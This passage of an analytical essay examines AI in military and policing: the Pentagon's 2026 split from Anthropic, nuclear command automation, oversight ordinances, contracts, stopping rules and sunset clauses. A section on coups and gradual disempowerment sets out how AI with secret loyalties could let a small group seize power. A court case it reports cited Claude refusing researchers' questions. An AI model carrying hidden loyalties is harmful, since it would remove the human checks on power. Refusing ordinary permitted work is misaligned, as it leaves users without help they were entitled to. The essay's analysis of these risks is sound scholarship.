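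In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that today's models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

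Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met him on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", declared it a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

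Both men nevertheless allowed about six months for the change. The Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat to national security while requiring it to keep supplying Claude, which suggests that the military could not simply stop using Claude.

The Pentagon quickly arranged replacements for Anthropic's tools. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. At the end of August it added two more models to its general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). On 11 September, Vincent (2026) described the last stage of the move away from Anthropic in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. EuroZprávy.cz reports that the Pentagon has since confirmed that it no longer uses Anthropic's tools, and cites experts who said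 Claude was too closely integrated with Maven to be removed overnight.

The change took roughly seven months, counting from Trump's order to the Pentagon's deadline of 30 September. British police will need more than a year to go from testing a replacement face-matching algorithm to starting to use it. Dependence on Claude was real but fairly shallow, at least for a buyer with a presidential order, plenty of money and several rival products to choose from. A police force would have no such order and little money. Part of the delay may have been legal rather than technical, because a court had blocked some of the government's measures since the spring. A quick replacement also doesn't show that the new models are as accurate, or that analysts who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes can spot theirs.

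The Pentagon replaced the model but kept the targeting system. Feinberg signed his memo on Maven the same day Anthropic went to court. Replacing the model also removed a supplier that had insisted on limits to autonomous weapons. If a supplier's contract is what keeps a person in the loop, that protection is likely to last only as long as the buyer wants that supplier.

Two courts have reached different results, partly because the government used two different laws. The table is based on the California order and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

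| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
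| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The Washington judges split two to one. The dissenting judge thought the second law also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

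For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude, while civilian agencies are using more of it. They gained access to a 40% discount on 27 October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Even a complete court victory would not restore Anthropic's two limits, because the California judge also held that the Pentagon may choose its supplier.

### Nuclear command

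A nuclear attack could kill the people whose approval a counterattack requires. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation and put it into service in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In a crisis, the leadership could activate the system before any attack. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with the military command and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both were true, the crew would launch special rockets that flew across the country and radioed launch orders to the remaining missiles. The designers had considered a version with no crew, but the Soviet Union did not build it.

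Perimeter had a human in the loop, but the crew would have had very little to review, because they could not call anyone and depended on the sensors to know what had happened above ground. Stanislav Petrov had more information in September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles. He judged the warning false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it.

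Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, believed that it made war less likely. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths could wait to find out whether a doubtful warning was real instead of launching immediately. Automating one decision can therefore give people more time for another. Yarynich's argument is serious, but such a system might act on a false reading when nobody is left to correct it. Perimeter has also outlasted the state that built it. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it was still on duty.

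In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or provide a means of verifying it. Perimeter might satisfy their statement because its crew takes the final step. The statement also does not limit how much of the warning that reaches a president may come from software. But both countries can keep the promise without giving up much, because a country whose submarines can strike back after an attack gains little by removing people from the decision. The payoffs are therefore closer to the version of the game in which reassurance is enough.

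Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the talks to CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI means "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

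Neither account mentions nuclear weapons. Tang (2026) reports in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement on nuclear war after a separate meeting that day. They agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the passages Tang quotes do not mention AI.

Bessent's version covers all military decisions, so it is broader than the 2024 statement, but it is also vaguer. A commander who sends out a loitering munition for two hours is "involved" in whatever it hits, and nobody has said which actions count as major. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Antena 3 reports that in Geneva that same week, American diplomats mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control but hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

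### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but the special forces unit they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines did the work of such units, this check on rulers could disappear, and people might have no way to restore it.

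Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To seize power, or to keep it illegally, a small group needs the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and technical experts.
2. Any of these people may refuse, warn the public or change sides, which defeats some plots and deters others.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the same work, so the group would no longer need those people.
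4. The group would then need only control of the systems. A head of state could order machines that are openly loyal to him. Someone with access to their development could give them a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

The machines would have to replace only part of an army. The paper points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. The third step is the most doubtful because it assumes systems much more capable than a drone that dives at rocket launchers. But governments would buy such systems for ordinary military reasons, probably without asking each time how they would behave in a coup.

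*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar outcome could come about without anyone plotting it. States, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI becomes cheaper or better at these roles, institutions replace people with it, and those that hold back lose to competitors. A government that gets its revenue from automated industry and its security from machines has less to fear from strikes, protests or mutinies, so it has less reason to respond to its citizens. Losses of influence in one area can also lead to losses in another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws that might have protected them. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may no longer have enough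 influence to do so.

The two arguments call for different remedies. Auditing systems for hidden loyalties and dividing control of them among several institutions might prevent a coup. Neither measure would stop a gradual loss of influence, because every step in it can be legal and popular. Kulveit and colleagues also make the longer prediction, which covers several institutions at once. So far, the evidence for it is mainly historical analogy and reasoning about incentives.

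Automated forces still need people. Drones need technicians, ammunition, fuel and networks, and anyone who supplies these can refuse too. This is true of every current force, and it makes a wholly automated army a distant prospect. But a technician's refusal may take days to ground a fleet, while a coup can succeed in hours. Suppliers also have little control over what they have already delivered. Anthropic could refuse to provide the next version of Claude, but could not withdraw the one the Pentagon already had.

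Human forces also obey unlawful orders. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and later imprisoned him, and other soldiers carried out the crackdown, killing hundreds of people or more. Machines would at least not kill out of anger or fear. These points weaken the case for soldiers as a reliable safeguard, but soldiers are sometimes a decisive one, as in Moscow in 1991. A ruler who is unsure whether his troops will fire has a reason not to give the order.

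The most constructive response is to build systems that refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a core set of laws even when their users want them to break those laws. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and would break the law on command. A law-following system could be more dependable than a frightened conscript, and every copy of it would refuse an unlawful order.

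A law-following system works best when an order is plainly illegal, such as an order to arrest the members of a parliament. But many unlawful attacks result from factual errors. Such a system would have classified the school in Minab as a lawful military target if it had relied on the old database entry. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law before giving the order, and whoever controls the software may be able to retrain it.

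Under a Washington appeals court ruling, a company that builds lawful refusal into a military model also risks losing its contracts, unless Congress requires the same of every supplier. The court accepted that a model that might refuse during an operation can be a national security risk, even if its maker has no hostile intent. The Pentagon's fear that a model might fail soldiers in combat is reasonable, and a badly designed refusal could cost lives. Steptoe reports that part of the evidence was Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, according to the California order.

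## Keeping the option to go back

An agency loses some of its freedom to refuse an automated system when it signs the contract, and more with each year of use. It can slow this loss by seeking public approval before the purchase, writing exit rights into the contract, and keeping staff who can still do the work by hand. A legislature can also set an end date for the authority to use the system. American cities have tried public approval for more than a decade. For some of the other measures, the best evidence comes from medicine and aviation.

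### Before purchase: public approval

In Oakland, California, police who want new surveillance technology take the proposal to a commission of nine volunteers. The city council has to consider the commission's advice and can approve the technology only if the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) compares Oakland with Detroit and with Allegheny County, and attributes Oakland's relative success to four features: the council had the power to refuse before anyone proposed a particular system, the reviewers are independent of the police, the police have to justify the technology, and they must report every year.

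Such ordinances have stopped some purchases. In Somerville, Massachusetts, police withdrew their requests for licence plate readers and video analysis software after councillors objected, according to *What are surveillance oversight ordinances?* by the campaign group Restore the Fourth. In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, Fidler (2020) found that seven of the 14 places were actively overseeing police technology, four were not, and three were too new or too poorly documented to judge. The inactive places tended to be small and may have had nothing to review.

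Approval works only if the police tell the council what they want to use. Seattle passed an ordinance in 2013, but three years later reporters found that its police had secretly acquired software for monitoring social media. In Oakland, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents that the commission had requested. The commission's members were volunteers, with no full-time staff to follow up on the requests.

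Exemptions can also be so broad that the rule rarely applies. Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote before police deploy new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police department defines. A safer exemption would expire after a few weeks unless the council voted to extend it.

An ordinance should cover equipment the city already owns, because its use can change. San Diego installed more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and sensors, partly to save energy and study traffic, and police later used the footage to investigate crimes. Cities Today reports that in 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras and sensors switched off until the city had an ordinance. The ordinance then gave existing technology a one-year grace period.

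### Searches that someone else runs

San Francisco banned facial recognition in 2019, but its police could still ask others to run searches for them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that the Washington Post found at least five attempts to do this, none successful, and 13 requests by police in Austin, Texas, which also has a ban. San Francisco's police later admitted to getting round the ban six times, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. Officers may not always have intended to get round the ban. Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches* describes a case in which they sent neighbouring agencies a bulletin with a suspect's photograph, and one of those agencies ran the search.

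A ban therefore has to cover the results an officer receives, whoever runs the software. An officer who receives a match without asking for one would have to record it and could not use it as grounds for an arrest.

New Orleans banned facial recognition and predictive policing in December 2020, but later relaxed the ban and failed to enforce the remaining restrictions. An earlier draft of the ban had included approval and reporting procedures for the city's whole surveillance system, but the council removed them, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). Violent crime then rose and the police force shrank. The police, the mayor and a coalition of local businesses pressed for a repeal, and in July 2022 the council voted four to two to lift the ban.

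Two weeks later, the council considered requiring police to get a judge's approval for each search. The judges objected that they did not know enough about the technology, so the council dropped the idea and required quarterly reports instead (The Lens, *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

The reports soon produced evidence. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) reports that police used the software for 13 searches between October 2022 and July 2023. Five produced a possible match, but police arrested none of the people matched. This does not prove the software useless, because the city allowed searches only for violent crimes and missing people, and the state office that ran them was slow. Still, the results were disappointing for what the mayor had called a "force multiplying tool", and the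 council did not bring back the ban. It had required reports without deciding what results would make it vote again.

Officers meanwhile used a faster method that the ordinance prohibited. From early 2023, a private camera network called Project NOLA sent live alerts to their phones. At least 34 arrests followed, and police reported none of them to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025. Two council members proposed to legalise them, but one withdrew the proposal that August, as Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports.

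*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails showing that officers were still sending the network photographs of suspects in November 2025. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, presumes that the practice has continued since, but has no proof. To check whether a system is off, an auditor would need the network's records as well as the police department's.

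### In the contract: data, audits and a way out

Some suppliers require police to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can keep a product's workings from courts and the public. Only three of the 14 places that Fidler studied banned them, and another two required the police to publish them. A contract that keeps the option to leave needs at least these terms:

- **Data export.** The agency gets back its original images, watchlists and logs in a format that another supplier can read.
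- **Audit access.** An outside tester can run planted cases and inspect the logs, and the supplier must announce any change to the software in advance.
- **Termination.** The agency can end the contract without a penalty and without proving that the supplier did anything wrong.

The last term is routine in American federal contracts. The government can end a contract "for convenience", and it then pays for the work done and the cost of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. Austin considered a five-year contract for park security cameras at about $400,000 a year. Without this right, a city that left such a contract after one year could owe about $1.6 million for the remaining four.

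A right to leave does not replace the work the system did. Even the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

### During a pilot: stopping rules

A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will end a trial. Medical researchers use such rules because people who have invested in a treatment may explain away bad results. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, stopped its trial of combined hormone therapy early, after breast cancers exceeded a limit the researchers had set beforehand.

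A police force could write down in advance that a camera trial will end after scanning 500,000 faces unless it has led to at least five arrests for serious offences. These numbers are invented, but the British Transport Police trial would have failed this test because its alerts led to no arrests. A trial in Croydon, which Biometric Update reports produced 19 alerts and nine arrests, would pass if at least five of the arrests were for serious offences. The force would also need a rule for harm, such as ending the trial at once if most of the first 20 people stopped were misidentified.

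Police sometimes abandon a failed trial without such a rule. Tampa, Florida, began using live facial recognition on its streets in 2001. Police logs obtained by the ACLU showed that the system had not identified anyone in the police database, and the department admitted it had not used the software for months. But the public learned this only because Florida has a strong open records law.

A trial without an end date can also become normal practice. In January 2020, London's police announced that they would move from trials of live facial recognition to operational use, although Parliament had not voted on it. A trial should therefore end on a fixed date unless someone outside the force decides to continue it.

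Switching a system off has costs, but it can also produce evidence of whether the system worked. Austin put camera trailers in parks in 2022 and removed them in August 2025. Car burglaries fell by more than half while the trailers were there, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin City Council removes agenda item to vote on AI security cameras*. A council member said that burglaries in one park "immediately went back up" after the removal. One park is weak evidence, but the rise is a better reason to bring the cameras back than the earlier fall alone, which might have had another cause.

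### In operation: people who can work without the system

An agency can keep some staff who do the work by hand and give them a random share of real cases, so that they stay in practice. Comparing their results with those of staff who use the software also shows how much the software adds. The rest of the staff need regular exercises with the software off, in which the agency records how many cases they complete and how many mistakes they make.

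A general instruction to practise may achieve little. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that autopilots were eroding their skills. A government audit three years later found that the regulator had no good way to know how often pilots did so. Police rules should therefore specify the number of exercises and require somebody outside the unit to check the results.

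**What a retained unit is worth.** All the numbers in this example are invented. A force replaces its manual identification unit with software but keeps a quarter of the unit, at a cost of 0.5 million a year, or 2 million over four years. Rebuilding the unit from nothing would cost 6 million, and the example assumes that the retained quarter avoids all of this. Let *p* be the chance that the force has to go back within the four years. On money alone, retention pays if:

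6*p* > 2, or *p* > 1/3

A one-third chance over four years is equivalent to about 10% a year. A manager who considers a return unlikely would close the unit.

But rebuilding takes 18 months, and the public suffers during that time. Either the force does without identifications and some offenders stay free, or it keeps using software that it knows to be faulty. If *h* is the harm per month in millions, retention pays when:

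*p* > 2 ÷ (6 + 18*h*)

| Invented harm per month | Cost of going back without a retained unit | Retention pays if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 million | 33% |
| 0.25 million | 10.5 million | 19% |
| 0.5 million | 15 million | 13% |
| 1 million | 24 million | 8% |

The result depends heavily on how much a quarter of a unit can do. If it avoids only half the rebuilding cost and half the harm, every threshold doubles, and the 19% becomes 38%. The identifications the unit makes in the meantime reduce its net cost, which lowers the thresholds.

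Nobody has a reliable figure for *p*. The systems that Chicago and Los Angeles dropped can't be used to estimate it, because they are well known for having ended. A force can instead list what might compel it to go back, such as a court ruling, a failed test of its reviewers, a cyberattack or the loss of its supplier, and ask whether their combined probability plausibly exceeds the threshold. Without a retained unit, the force is also likely to be reluctant to suspend even a bad system. The calculation leaves out this reluctance, although it may be the best reason to keep the unit.

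### At fixed dates: sunset clauses

The digital rights group EFF recommends that city councils review their approvals of surveillance technology every year and decide whether to change or withdraw them. A sunset clause is stricter because the authority to use a system ends unless the council votes to renew it. With only an annual review, the system keeps running if the council neglects the review.

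France tried this with software that searches camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. A law passed before the 2024 Paris Olympics allowed police to test it until 31 March 2025. The official evaluation found that performance varied widely between tasks and sites. The deadline forced a vote, and Parliament extended the experiment to 2027 despite the mixed results. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension, but only because it was too loosely connected to the transport security law that contained it.

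Renewal can also become a habit. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000.

Legislators facing a deadline may renew to avoid blame for the next crime. A better clause would require the agency, some months before the vote, to publish specific evidence, including arrests, false alerts, the reviewers' test results and a comparison with the manual unit. If the evidence is missing, the clause would allow only a short renewal. The supplier's contract should end on the same date, or the cost of breaking it becomes another argument for renewal.

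### The case against reversibility

These measures take money and time from other police work. If a force never has to go back, the 2 million it spends on a retained unit buys little beyond the unit's own identifications, and that money could have paid for detectives. A supplier that may lose its contract after a year has to recover its costs sooner, so it will charge more or invest less in the product. Small companies are least able to bear that risk, so contracts that are easy to end could leave an agency with fewer alternatives to switch to.

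Delay is the most serious objection when a system saves lives. In November 2026, Atlanta's council debated a proposal that would require public review of licence plate readers and a full council vote before police use facial recognition. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology* reports that the police chief linked more than 62% of the year's homicide arrests to plate readers. Some of those arrests would have happened without the readers, but probably not all. A council member answered that the city had gone six years without rules and did not know how many people the technology's mistakes had harmed. Atlanta could address both concerns by leaving the existing readers on while it reviews them, but this would not prevent delay for a new system that needs a council vote before police can use it.

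The case against reversibility is strongest where people could not do the work anyway, as in defence against incoming rockets, and where mistakes are noticed quickly and do little harm, as in a search of station recordings for a missing child. It is much weaker for live facial recognition in the street and for lists of suspects or targets, because many errors go unnoticed and people lose the skills needed to replace the software. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be worth giving something up to avoid an irreversible step if one expects to learn more later. An agency that keeps no records learns little, so it gains much less from keeping the option to go back.

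### Which measures work for weapons

Authorisations that expire could also work well for military systems. A legislature could approve an autonomous weapon system for one kind of target in one region for a year, and a commander's permission for a mission could lapse after a few hours. Britain's Armed Forces Act, which covers the armed forces as a whole, already expires unless Parliament renews it. This guarantees a debate, though Parliament has always renewed the Act. By contrast, the US Congress set no end date when it authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and presidents were still relying on that authorisation two decades later.

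If the legal authority for an automated weapon lapses during a war, the lapse should not leave soldiers defenceless. The law could let them keep using the weapon but require a person to approve each target from then on.

Armies can also practise with radio links cut and software switched off. They can jam the link to a loitering munition over a test range to learn whether it flies home or destroys itself as designed. They can take the targeting software away from a headquarters for a day to learn how many targets its staff can check by hand. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

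Public approval carries over to military use only in part, because a legislative committee would have to hear the evidence in secret and outsiders could not check its judgment. Stopping rules work in trials but are risky in combat, because an enemy who knew that three mistaken strikes would ground a weapon could try to cause them with decoys. The right to end a contract does little about weapons the military already has, but it matters for software that needs constant updates.

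Keeping a manual unit makes sense for target lists, which analysts can still prepare by hand, but not for rocket defence, because no crew can aim at incoming rockets by eye. Trained operators are also worth keeping because two rival armies that agreed to restore human approval could do so quickly only if both still had people who could check targets.
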